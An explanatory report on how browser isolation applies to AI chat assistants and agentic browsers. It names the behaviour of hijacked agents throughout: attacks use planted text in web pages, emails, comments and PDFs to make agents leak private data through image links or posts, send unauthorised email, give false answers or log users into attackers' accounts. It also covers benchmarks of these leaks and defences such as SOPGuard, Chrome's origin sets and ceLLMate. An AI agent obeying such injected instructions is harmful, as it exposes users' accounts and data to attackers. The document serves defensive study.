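A sandboxed frame is a page embedded in another page, with restrictions on what it can do. The surrounding site can prevent the frame from running scripts, submitting forms, opening new windows, starting downloads or navigating the page around it. The browser can also give the frame a unique origin, so that its scripts can't read the surrounding site's cookies or stored data. Since version 127, desktop Chromium has also run frames with a unique origin in a separate process.

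A content security policy (CSP) is a list that a website sends with a page to tell the browser where the page may load things from. In an example from W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3*, a company allows scripts only from its own delivery server. If an attacker inserts a reference to a script hosted elsewhere, the browser won't run it. W3C says a CSP can reduce the harm from injected content but doesn't replace checking what goes into the page.

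A CSP is easy to get wrong. A site can set a default rule for most kinds of content, such as fonts, but web.dev's *Content security policy* lists several settings the default doesn't cover. One controls where forms may send data. If a site omits this setting, its forms can send data anywhere, however strict its other rules are.

Anthropic uses both methods for Artifacts, small web applications that Claude writes and displays beside the conversation. According to Willison (2025), a software developer, a sandboxed frame and a CSP limit the applications' access to browser storage and outside services. If Artifacts ran as an ordinary part of the chat page, a malicious one could probably read the user's other conversations.

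### How the layers applied to a chat assistant

The model ran on the provider's servers, not in the browser tab. It sent text to the page, so it could affect the user's computer only through the page.

Suppose an attacker got a model to write a malicious script, and the chat site ran it by mistake. The script could not read files or start programs, because the rendering process has no permission to do either. The same-origin policy would stop it from reading a bank page open in another tab. If the script also exploited a bug in the rendering engine, site isolation would keep the bank's cookies and saved password out of its process. The attacker would need another flaw, in the browser process or the operating system, to get further.

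Within the chat site, however, the script could read the conversation and any files the user had uploaded, or send messages from the user's account. Browsers treat everything with the same origin as equally trusted, so the site has to protect itself with sandboxed frames and a Content Security Policy (CSP).

Chat sites have since added connectors, which link an assistant to services such as email or cloud storage. The provider's server contacts the service directly, using permission the user has granted. The browser's isolation has no effect on this traffic, so an assistant in a perfectly isolated tab can still read a mailbox the user has connected.

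### Code that runs on the provider's computers

When someone asks a chat assistant to analyse a spreadsheet, the assistant often writes a short program to do it. On Claude's website, that program runs in the remote container described earlier, where it can't reach the files on the user's computer.

This moves the danger to the provider. Many customers' containers run on the same infrastructure, so a program that broke out of one might reach another customer's data or Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic says that for the chat website it has to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers safe from one another, but has no user machine to defend.

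Anthropic uses gVisor, a container system originally from Google. gVisor puts its own software between the program and the host's kernel. That software handles most of the program's requests itself, so the program is less likely to escape through a flaw in the kernel.

Most of Anthropic's security work on this system before launch was conventional. It covered network settings, authentication between internal services, and the software that starts and manages the containers. The engineers focused their review on the parts they had written, because gVisor had already withstood well-resourced attackers for years. This work is much the same whether a model or a person wrote the code in the container, and cloud companies have long had to run strangers' code safely.

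### What the tab never protected

Neither the browser nor the chat site can limit what a command does once the user has copied it out of the tab and run it.

The browser also does not protect secrets that the user types or pastes into the chat. If a programmer pastes in a configuration file to ask about an error, any password in the file goes to the provider's servers and becomes part of the model's input. The same-origin policy does not apply, because the user chose to send the file's contents.

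A secret in the conversation can leak through images and links. Chat pages usually display the model's text as formatted content, which may include images from other servers. To show an image, the browser sends a request to the address in the text. If a user asks for a summary of a document that contains a prompt injection, the model may write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes part of the conversation. The browser requests the image automatically, and the server records the address. The user may notice only a missing image. A link can leak data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

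In this attack, every browser layer works as designed. The chat page sends information to another origin, which the same-origin policy allows, and reads nothing back. The chat site has to prevent the leak itself, for example with a CSP that allows images only from its own servers.

Salesforce fixed a problem of this kind in its business agent in September 2025. According to Willison, the company first audited and corrected its CSP, then added a list of trusted addresses to prevent the agent from producing links to any others. The list applies before the text reaches the browser, so it also covers links that a user might click.

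However, CSP is a poor tool for this. Mike West, an editor of the CSP standard, writes in *Exfiltration mitigation through connection allowlists* that CSP was not made to stop data from leaking out of a site, and that in practice it fails to. A site has to set separate rules for images, fonts, scripts and so on. CentralCSP points out in *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser* that even a full set of rules does not properly cover redirects or WebRTC, the technology behind video calls in the browser.

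West proposed a replacement that gives web pages egress control. The site provides one list of permitted destinations, and the browser refuses every other connection. Helme explains in *Connection Allowlist* that the browser also refuses redirects and WebRTC unless the site specifically permits them. The list only limits where a malicious script can send data and does not stop the script from running.

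Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* states that the feature shipped in Chrome 152. CentralCSP advises websites to try it in a mode that only reports violations, and not to depend on it yet. Both companies sell tools for managing such policies. Even a mature version will not stop an attacker who can collect data through a permitted destination.

### Using the browser as a sandbox for agents

Paul Kinlan, who works with web developers at Google, has proposed running agents inside the browser's existing sandbox. In a post quoted in Willison's *the browser is the sandbox*, Kinlan argues that thirty years of work have produced "a sandbox specifically designed to run incredibly hostile, untrusted code". He built a demonstration called Co-do to test whether something like Claude Cowork could run in a browser tab.

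An agent's sandbox has to control file access, network connections and code execution, and Kinlan found a browser feature for each. The user picks a folder, and the page can then read and change the files in it, which extends the old file picker from single files to whole folders. A content security policy (CSP) and sandboxed frames limit network connections. Programs run as WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers can run quickly with no more access than a script has.

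The proposal is strongest at protecting the host. The agent could damage the chosen folder but not the rest of the disk, and the user would have nothing to install. Attackers have also tested browser isolation far more thoroughly than any sandbox written recently for a particular agent.

Co-do is weaker at preventing leaks. It sends its requests to a model on a provider's server, so the contents of any file the agent reads may leave the computer in normal use. It relies on Content Security Policy (CSP) to block other destinations, a purpose for which West considers CSP unsuited. Connection allowlists might solve much of that problem.

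Another experiment avoids the remote provider altogether. *Agentic AI in a Smolbox*, by remyhax, describes a complete Linux virtual machine that runs in a browser tab together with a language model, which uses the computer's own graphics processor. No file has to go to a server, but the model has to be small enough to run on the user's computer. The user can add a folder that the virtual machine can only read, so the agent can't damage the original files, but it can't edit them in place either.

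In *The Browser as a Sandbox*, Kinlan calls sandboxing "only half the battle" and says the technology must still be shown to be useful. A browser-based agent seems well suited to sorting, converting or summarising a folder of documents. It is less suited to programming, because an agent usually needs the compilers, test programs and databases installed on the developer's computer, and browsers are designed to stop web pages from reaching them.

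## What happens to the browser's protections when an agent operates the browser?

When an agent operates the browser, the browser still enforces all of its rules, but they no longer reliably keep websites apart. The agent can usually read what the user can see and type where the user can type, so it can copy a private page from one site to another. In a benchmark from June 2026, text planted on the second site caused two well-known agentic browsers to do this in about two thirds of runs.

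### How data crosses from one site to another

Suppose a user asks an agent to check whether a prescription is ready, and then to answer a comment on Reddit.

1. The agent opens the pharmacy's website, where the user is already logged in, and reads the page.
2. The harness adds the page's text to the interaction history, which the model receives at every step.
3. The agent tells the user that the prescription is ready. The name of the drug and the user's insurance number stay in the history.
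4. The agent opens the Reddit thread. One of the comments contains a prompt injection that asks for the prescription details.
5. The model treats the comment as an instruction, and the agent types the details into the reply box and posts them.

The same-origin policy doesn't stop this kind of leak because it restricts scripts, and Wang and colleagues explain that the leak doesn't need one. The agent reads the pharmacy's page with the browser's own tools and types the details into Reddit as a person would, so no script on Reddit requests data from the pharmacy. Between the two visits, the details are in the agent's history, where the browser keeps no record of which site they came from.

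Site isolation doesn't help either, because the agent has permission to read both pages.

Wang and colleagues argue that copying by an agent violates the policy when the user hasn't authorised it, whereas copying by a person does not. The planted comment works like a hostile script, except that the agent carries it out instead of the browser.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. This makes it much weaker. Browser makers would treat a same-origin policy that failed once in a thousand attempts as a serious bug, but the same failure rate would be a good result for a model resisting prompt injection.

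### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a more general form of this problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. It also let customers choose a file for its debugging output. One customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

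The operating system had checked the compiler's permission correctly. But the compiler was acting for both the company and the customer, and it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

In an agentic browser, the agent is the deputy, the user's accounts are the authority, and a hostile web page makes the request. The accounts make the problem severe. When a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) that agentic browsers automatically reuse these cookies for the agent's requests. A strong password or a code sent to the user's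 phone then helps little, because the user has usually entered both before the agent starts. The agent's blast radius includes every account that is logged in at the time, often including an email account that can be used to reset the passwords of others.

A confused deputy can do serious damage without moving any data between websites. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on Atlas, the company's agentic browser. The attacker sends the user an email containing a prompt injection. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the injected instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. Everything happens inside the user's mailbox, so even a perfect barrier between websites would not have stopped the attack.

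OpenAI found this attack with a language model it had trained to attack the agent. The attacking model could test each attack in a simulator before using it and could read the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. It learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Most earlier automated testing had found only simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call.

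### Trail of Bits' threat model

Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and blamed its successes on inadequate isolation. Its analysis divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- The chat context holds the conversation and the rest of the agent's working state.
- Third-party servers usually run the model, so any data that reaches them has left the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, each with its own private data.
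- The external network is everything else on the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

Each of the agent's tools moves data between these zones. Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that violate the boundaries. "Injection" brings untrusted material, such as a stranger's web page or PDF, into the chat context. "Context in" brings in private data from the user's websites. "Reverse context in" uses the chat context to change something in the user's browsing, such as which account is logged in. "Context out" sends data from the chat context to the external network.

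Users want some of these movements. For example, anyone who asks for a summary of their inbox is asking for "context in". The worst attacks combine several movements.

| What Trail of Bits achieved | Violations combined | Older web attack it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Injection | Reflected cross-site scripting |
| Theft of the conversation | Injection, context out | Reflected cross-site scripting |
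| Theft of data from another website | Injection, context in, context out | Cross-site request forgery |
| Theft of data from the website that carries the injection | Injection, context out | Persistent cross-site scripting |
| Logging the user in to the attacker's account | Injection, reverse context in | (no comparison given) |
| Adding websites to the user's browsing history | Injection, reverse context in | (no comparison given) |

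In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to include the attacker's script in one of its pages, and the browser runs the script as if the website had written it. In the reflected kind, the script is usually in a link, and the website copies it into the page it sends back. In the persistent kind, the website stores the script, perhaps in a comment, and delivers it to everyone who opens the page.

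Trail of Bits got an agent to give false answers by planting text in a web page and in a PDF. The agent claimed in one case that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, and in another it recommended a company that doesn't exist. The planted text also made the agent show a harmless description of the document when the user asked for a summary.

In the persistent version, Trail of Bits sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other conversations and leaked them. The same attack could work on any website that displays text from strangers, including LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia.

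Prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting in that both attacks depend on software treating data as instructions. A website can defend against cross-site scripting by converting the special characters in a comment so that the browser displays a script instead of running it. Language models have no equivalent defense, however, because instructions and data both reach them as ordinary text.

Cross-site request forgery resembles the confused deputy more closely. A hostile page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another website, such as a bank. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie, so the bank treats the request as genuine. Trail of Bits calls its agent attack, which stole data from other websites, "functionally identical" to this, but the agent version is worse in two ways. In the older attack, the same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the bank's reply,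 so the attacker can cause a payment but can't see the balance. An agent reads the reply and can pass it on. Websites also guard against forged requests by putting a secret value in their forms that other websites can't read. An agent opens the real form, which already contains that value.

The attack on the login also resembles an older attack, usually called login request forgery. The user asks for a summary of a page, and the agent opens a link that logs the browser in to an account the attacker controls. If the user doesn't notice, they may type in private information that the attacker can later read.

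Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to take part in a coordinated disclosure. It also gives no success rates, so its results show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. It reports that the models' safety training did little to stop the attacks, and that it found ways to leak data even when the agent could contact only approved websites.

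The browser's older protections can also weaken, because many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use a prompt injection to send the agent to a page that exploits one of the unfixed bugs, and from there try to take over the browser.

### Which products let the agent cross origins

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven named products using a page embedded in another page. For example, an attacker's page displays part of a bank's website in a frame, and the same-origin policy prevents the attacker's scripts from reading the framed content. The user asks the agent to summarise the page. A prompt injection instructs the agent to include the framed content in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

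Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this theft on Atlas when its agent could take actions. Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so a successful prompt injection could lead to the same theft there. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox had more limited abilities and stronger security. The most restrictive products gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format, while most of the least restrictive ones let the agent use the browser much as a person would.

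The attack works only if the bank allows other websites to frame its pages and the browser sends the bank's cookies to the frame. It can also run in the other direction, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the page that displays it. A website can't prevent this by refusing to let other websites frame its pages.

Some agents could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because, as a browser extension, it has unusually strong powers, including the ability to insert scripts into web pages.

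### SOPBench

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents carry data between origins. In most of its tests, the user first gives the agent an ordinary task on a page containing private information, then another on a page where an attacker has planted text. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker requested. Partial and reworded leaks don't count, so the scores are conservative.

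The source pages fall into ten categories: online shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, recruitment, documents, health insurance and pharmacies. The five destinations imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Pairing each category with each destination gives 50 combinations. On a website like GitHub, the attacker can only post, as any user can, but the attacker owns the Google form and controls its content.

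Three of the five agentic browsers are open source: BrowserOS and two older research systems, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. Wang and colleagues tested these three with three OpenAI models, running each combination 100 times per model. Comet and Atlas needed a person to operate them, so the researchers ran each combination only three times per model on those two.

Leak rates vary widely, even for one browser and one model. BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in an average of 20% of runs when the destination was Reddit and 98% when it was Google Forms. For Reddit, the rate was 3% when the data came from a recruitment site. For Google Forms, it was 100% for nine of the ten source categories. Two likely reasons for the higher rate with Google Forms are that the attacker fully controls the form and that people normally enter personal details in forms.

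The low rates depended on a weak attack, in which Wang and colleagues wrote the planted texts by hand. They then had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly, testing each version in a complete browsing session and using the failures to guide the next rewrite. With the rewritten texts, the rate for attacks leading from the recruitment site to Reddit rose from 3% to 49%, and the average for Reddit from 20% to just over 50%.

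The software around the model also mattered. With hand-written attacks, GPT-5.4 leaked insurance data to Reddit in 81% of runs in SeeAct but only 7% in BrowserOS. BrowserOS includes a warning about prompt injection in the model's standing instructions, which may explain some of the difference, though the warning didn't help on Google Forms.

Wang and colleagues report the Comet and Atlas results as 50 separate scores for each model, each out of three. The table gives the totals by destination, with 30 runs in each cell.

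| Destination | Atlas, GPT-5.5 | Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| Discord | 19 | 14 | 16 |
| GitHub | 12 | 15 | 23 |
| Reddit | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Google Forms | 29 | 28 | 30 |
| All (of 150) | 99 (66%) | 92 (61%) | 100 (67%) |

Each individual score is weak evidence because it rests on only three runs. If the true rate for some combination were 40%, all three runs would still leak about 6% of the time, and among 50 such combinations that would happen about three times. The totals are much more reliable. They are similar for the two commercial products, Atlas and Comet, and too close to rank one product against the other or Comet's models against each other. All of these runs used hand-written attacks, and automated attacks might have produced higher totals.

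### Leaks without an attacker

Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with no attacker. They embedded a page containing private data in a page from another origin and gave BrowserOS a harmless task, such as summarising the whole page and writing the summary in a text box on it. The agent copied private data from the embedded page in every run, with all three models and all nine combinations of source and destination.

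The 100% rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the agent was following the user's request to summarize everything on the page, and the embedded content was on the page. A person looking at the screen might not have known that part of it came from another website. The result shows that BrowserOS put no boundary between the two origins, but it doesn't measure how often people would ask for such a summary on a page like that.

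Wang and colleagues saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained planted text. So the agents did not leak data from one website to the next merely because it was still in their history. But these were short sessions with two websites and clearly separate tasks, and an agent that works for hours across a dozen accounts would have more opportunities to mix up data between them.

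### How far the SOPBench figures carry over to real use

Most of SOPBench's pages are synthetic, so that no test exposes a real person's data or posts anything in public. GPT-5.4 wrote them to resemble real websites. A model might behave differently on a real bank's website, but a small test with saved copies of real pages suggests that using synthetic pages didn't inflate the results. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked in 40–61% of runs on the copies of X, compared with 27–55% for the same three kinds of source on the synthetic version. On the copies of Google Forms, it leaked in 97–98% of runs.

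The attacker's assumed knowledge seems a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues wrote each planted instruction to request the specific information involved in the user's previous task. Someone who posts a comment on Reddit doesn't know whether the next reader's agent has just visited a pharmacy or an airline. A real attacker would have to guess, or ask for anything private in the history, and SOPBench doesn't measure how well either approach works.

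In another respect, the benchmark is too narrow. It tests only for leaks of data already in the agent's history, so a user who started a new conversation before going to Reddit would presumably be safe from the attacks it tests. Trail of Bits got agents to fetch private data from websites where the user was logged in, and a new conversation would not prevent that.

The models tested are also no longer the latest. They did not include Claude Opus 5, which resisted every attack in the 129 browser scenarios described earlier. Newer models would probably do better on hand-written attacks, but it is unclear whether they would also resist automatically refined ones. Even with a newer model, the browser itself would still not make the check.

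### What the makers say about the remaining risk

In its December 2025 account of Atlas, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said that it is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out when a task didn't need their accounts, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to deal with all their email.

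When OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025, its head of security recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". Willison, who quoted the statement, worried that talk of several layers of defence would give people a false sense of security, since an attack that is harder but still possible will eventually get through. The advice is also weak because strangers write much of what appears on sites that many people would call trustworthy, such as GitHub and Instagram.

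Atlas no longer exists. OpenAI said in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that it would stop working on August 9, 2026, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes two replacements: a browser built into the app, which can log in to accounts, and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers, where agents work remotely.

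The access has therefore moved to other products. In May 2026, OpenAI's *In-app browser* guide for its programming tool, Codex, described a browser without logins or cookies, which would have prevented most of the attacks on a user's accounts. The browser in the desktop app now supports logins, saved passwords and a lasting state, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI recommends the Chrome extension for tasks that need accounts the user is already logged in to.

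OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to treat website content as untrusted, keep tasks specific, and stop the agent if it opens the wrong account or page. By default, ChatGPT also asks before it uses a new website. This check would catch an agent heading to an attacker's unfamiliar address, but it would do little in the situation SOPBench tests, because the user has already asked the agent to work on the website where the data ends up. Although the advice to treat content as untrusted is addressed to users, the model has to follow it while reading.

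Anthropic gives a similar warning about its own extension, now called Claude in Chrome. It calls prompt injection the biggest risk for AI tools that use a browser, and says it protects the extension with classifiers but inherent risks remain.

*AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) describes a test in which the security company LayerX presented a web page as a game with its own rules. All six AI browser tools in the test, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's extension, gave away sensitive data. According to LayerX, as reported in the Chinese trade press (文少, 2026, *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*), OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report on Comet without making a change, and Anthropic issued a fix that didn't work.

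Perplexity also faces a class action over Comet. *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (Chen, 2026) reports that the case concerns whether the setting that controls access to a user's browsing history works. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

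## Can the boundaries between websites be rebuilt for agents?

The boundaries can be rebuilt in part. Software outside the model can stop an agent from carrying data between websites, and researchers and Google have designed several ways to do it. The strictest designs prevent much of what people want an agent for. The more permissive ones leave a model or the user to decide which transfers are acceptable, and either can decide wrongly. A barrier between websites doesn't stop an attack that stays within one site.

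### A browser without the user's accounts

The simplest approach is to give the agent its own browser. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser, or a minimal one inside a sandbox, that can't use or change the user's cookies, browsing history or the data that websites store on the computer. Websites then treat the agent as a visitor who hasn't logged in.

This browser doesn't need to check the agent's actions for leaks from the user's accounts, because the agent can't reach those accounts. If a prompt injection gets the agent to try opening the user's mailbox, the agent finds a login page. A hostile page also can't use the agent to log the user in to an attacker's account, since the agent's cookies never enter the user's own browser. The page can still mislead the agent or get it to leak anything the user has typed into the conversation.

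Without the user's logins, the agent can't check a prescription or answer a message. Trail of Bits acknowledges that this removes much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive. It suggests asking the user to log in again, inside the agent's browser, when a task needs an account. This is a nuisance, but an attack can then reach only the accounts the user chose for the agent.

Trail of Bits also suggests replacing broad tools with narrow ones, such as a tool that works only with Gmail. An agent might need dozens of these, and would be of little use on a website that nobody had written a tool for.

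### Trail of Bits' extended same-origin policy

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of origins for each conversation. Every page that a tool loads goes on the list, and so does every attachment, with each file counting as a separate origin. The list determines where the agent may send requests:

- If the list is empty, the agent may contact any website.
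- If it has one origin, the agent may contact only that origin.
- If it has several, the agent may not contact any website.

The ban in the last case is needed because once text from several sources is in the conversation, nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output. The ban applies as if all of them did, so there is no need to rely on the model's account of its own behaviour.

Web search is hard to handle because the results come from many websites and the query can leak private data. Trail of Bits would allow a search only while the list of origins is empty, and would count it as adding several origins. Taken literally, this rule would let an agent search once and report what it found, but not open any of the results.

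The rule also permits attacks within a single origin. In Trail of Bits' Instagram attack, the rule would stop the agent from sending the contacts' names to the attacker's server, but an agent with a tool for using the page could still send them in an Instagram message.

Trail of Bits presents the rule as a proposal that needs further research, and gives no measurements of how it would perform.

### SOPGuard

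Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to let data cross between websites, but only after the user agrees. They built it into BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers they had tested. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database and labels it with the page's origin.
2. When the agent produces new text from stored text, such as a summary or an average, the new text inherits the labels of everything it came from.
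3. When the agent is about to write text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and shows a pop-up that names the origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

Inheriting labels is the difficult part. If *J* is the set of stored items that the agent used, and *O*ⱼ is the set of labels on item *j*, the new text should have the labels

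*O* = ⋃ *O*ⱼ, for all *j* in *J*.

An ordinary browser can't determine *J*, because that requires understanding where a summary came from. SOPGuard therefore prompts the model itself to list which earlier items it used. Including everything the agent has read so far would be more cautious, but an agent that had once looked at a bank's page would then trigger a warning whenever it typed anything on another website.

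Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the number of labels that appear in both the correct set and the model's set by the number that appear in either. If some text came from websites A and B and the model named only B, the score would be one half. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, and they caution that SOPGuard may not suit weaker models. A missing label doesn't always matter. In the example, writing the text to website C would still trigger a warning, because the text is labeled as coming from B. But writing it to B would trigger no warning, even though it contains data from A.

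On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00, both in the attacks and in the test with embedded pages but no attacker. Tasks took 2.07–5.79% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. The agent's success on four sets of ordinary tasks didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it, so the violation rate of zero doesn't reflect cases where someone approves the wrong transfer. The attacks in the main test also weren't designed to get past SOPGuard. In a further test of 100 cases, the planted text was also written to make the model treat whatever it was writing as having come only from the destination page. Hand-written versions barely changed the violation rate, while automatically refined ones raised it slightly but needed many more attempts. Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks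 may be possible.

They also built the benchmark on which SOPGuard scored zero. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it on a different benchmark, with 28 imitation websites and 56 attacks. To measure the defence and not the model's resistance, in most of the attacks they replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's as soon as planted instructions reached the model. They also assumed a user who never approves a harmful request.

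Even with this ideal user, 53.2–73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard helped some models much more than others. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks that planted instructions succeeded 97.6% of the time without a defence and 59.2% with SOPGuard. With Claude Opus 5.5, the rate fell only from 58.0% to 54.8%.

These figures don't contradict the zero on SOPBench, because Zverev and colleagues tested for more kinds of harm. Half of their attacks tried to make the agent take an unauthorised action in the user's account, which need not involve moving any data. Others leaked data within one website, for instance by posting private account details in a public comment. Neither kind of attack in itself triggers a question from SOPGuard. Zverev and colleagues were comparing it with their own design, but the gaps they identified follow directly from how SOPGuard works.

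### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets and User Alignment Critic

Google's design tries to restrict the agent to the websites that a task needs. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two "Agent Origin Sets" for each session. The model may receive content from read-only origins, and the agent may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including advertisements that a permitted page embeds from other origins. A hijacked agent could then leak data only from the permitted websites and only to the writable ones.

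A component called a gating function decides whether an origin belongs in the sets. The agent can propose a new website, but Chrome checks that the site is relevant before opening it. A web address can contain stolen data, so Chrome also requires any address a model writes to be a known, public one. This last check follows fixed rules and doesn't depend on a model.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's stated goal before the agent takes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, never the page's unfiltered content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user. But the critic has less context than the agent. It would probably catch an attempt to open the user's email during a shopping trip, but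 it might well miss one unwanted item in the cart.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits certain sensitive websites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before a payment, a message or another action with real consequences. A classifier also scans each page for prompt injections. Parker admits that it can't catch everything, and results for similar tools suggest that it shouldn't be the only defense. Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. WebSentinel missed the fewest attacks of the five, but it flagged between 6% and 44% of harmless pages, depending on the website.

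Parker says that Chrome first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent had no separate group of websites that it could read but not type into. Chrome's agent feature, auto browse, launched on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was adjusting the defences in response to real use.

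The most recent account is Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2*, from August 2026. It describes the critic as part of auto browse and says that Chrome restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task and requires a person's approval before high-stakes actions. It doesn't mention the read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now separates reading from writing.

In a test around the time of the launch, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Gemini in Chrome to summarize a page, and it still read embedded content from other origins. The full design should hide such content unless its origin is on the list. They may have tested the simpler version, or summaries may not have gone through the same checks as auto browse.

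### Shopping for a recipe

Some tasks have to cross websites, such as Parker's example of collecting ingredients on one and filling a shopping cart on another. Suppose a user asks an agent to read a lasagne recipe and order the ingredients from an online supermarket. The table shows how this task would go under three of the designs, assuming the agent starts a new conversation and types each ingredient into the supermarket's search box.

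| Step | Extended same-origin policy | SOPGuard | Chrome's full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the recipe | Allowed | Allowed, and the text gets the recipe site's label | Allowed if Chrome judges the site relevant |
| Write a shopping list | Allowed | Allowed, and the list inherits the label | Allowed |
| Open the supermarket | **Blocked** | Allowed | Allowed if Chrome judges the site relevant |
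| Search for mozzarella | Not reached | **Asks the user** | Allowed if the critic agrees |
| Add it to the cart | Not reached | Allowed, because a click writes no text | Allowed if the critic agrees |
| Pay | Not reached | Allowed, unless the agent types in text from another site | **Asks the user** |

Under the extended same-origin policy, the user ends up with a shopping list in the chat and an empty cart. They could presumably paste the list into a new conversation and send the agent to the supermarket from there. That would be safe, but the user would have to transfer the data by hand.

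SOPGuard completes the task, but its warnings may be tiresome. It checks each piece of text the agent writes, so a recipe with ten ingredients could produce ten pop-ups, each warning that data from a recipe website is about to enter a supermarket's website. A warning about private data would look much like the others.

Chrome doesn't ask the user to confirm anything until the payment, so every earlier step depends on its models. If a comment under the recipe contains a prompt injection telling the agent to fetch something from the user's mailbox, the gating function should refuse, because the lasagne task doesn't involve email. If the injection tells the agent to buy a gift card from the supermarket, the gating function wouldn't block it, because both websites are already permitted. The critic would have to recognise that the user didn't ask for a gift card. If it failed, the user could still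 notice the card when asked to confirm the payment.

### Permissions for actions

Limiting an agent to certain websites doesn't limit what it can do on them. An agent allowed to read email might also be able to delete it. Restricting its clicks is difficult because the same click can open a message or delete one, depending on what is on the screen. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that forbidding actions one by one didn't work. When they stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it searched for the website and clicked the result.

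ceLLMate is a browser extension that checks the requests the browser sends to a website's server. An agent can reach a checkout button in many ways, but it can place the order only if the browser sends the request for it.

The extension has to know what each request means, so each website would publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches requests to actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, would also write policies that permit or restrict those actions. When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of policies the task needs, using only the user's task description and the policy descriptions, before any web page can influence it. The user then confirms the selection, which stays fixed unless the user changes it.

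Meng and colleagues give an example similar to the lasagne task, in which the agent reads a shopping list from Gmail and adds the items to an Amazon cart. ceLLMate would ask the user for permission once, at the start, and then allow the necessary actions on both websites. If the task included a purchase, the policy could limit both the spending and the number of orders, since a $50 spending limit alone might not stop the agent from checking out two $49 carts.

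Three models selected exactly the right policies in more than 94% of tasks in retail, in travel and in version control. The remaining errors varied in seriousness, since leaving out a policy makes the task fail, whereas adding one gives the agent access it doesn't need. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and selected a policy for adding items to the cart. In the 32 retail tasks that also required extracting details such as the maximum price, the models got both the policies and the details right 81–97% of the time.

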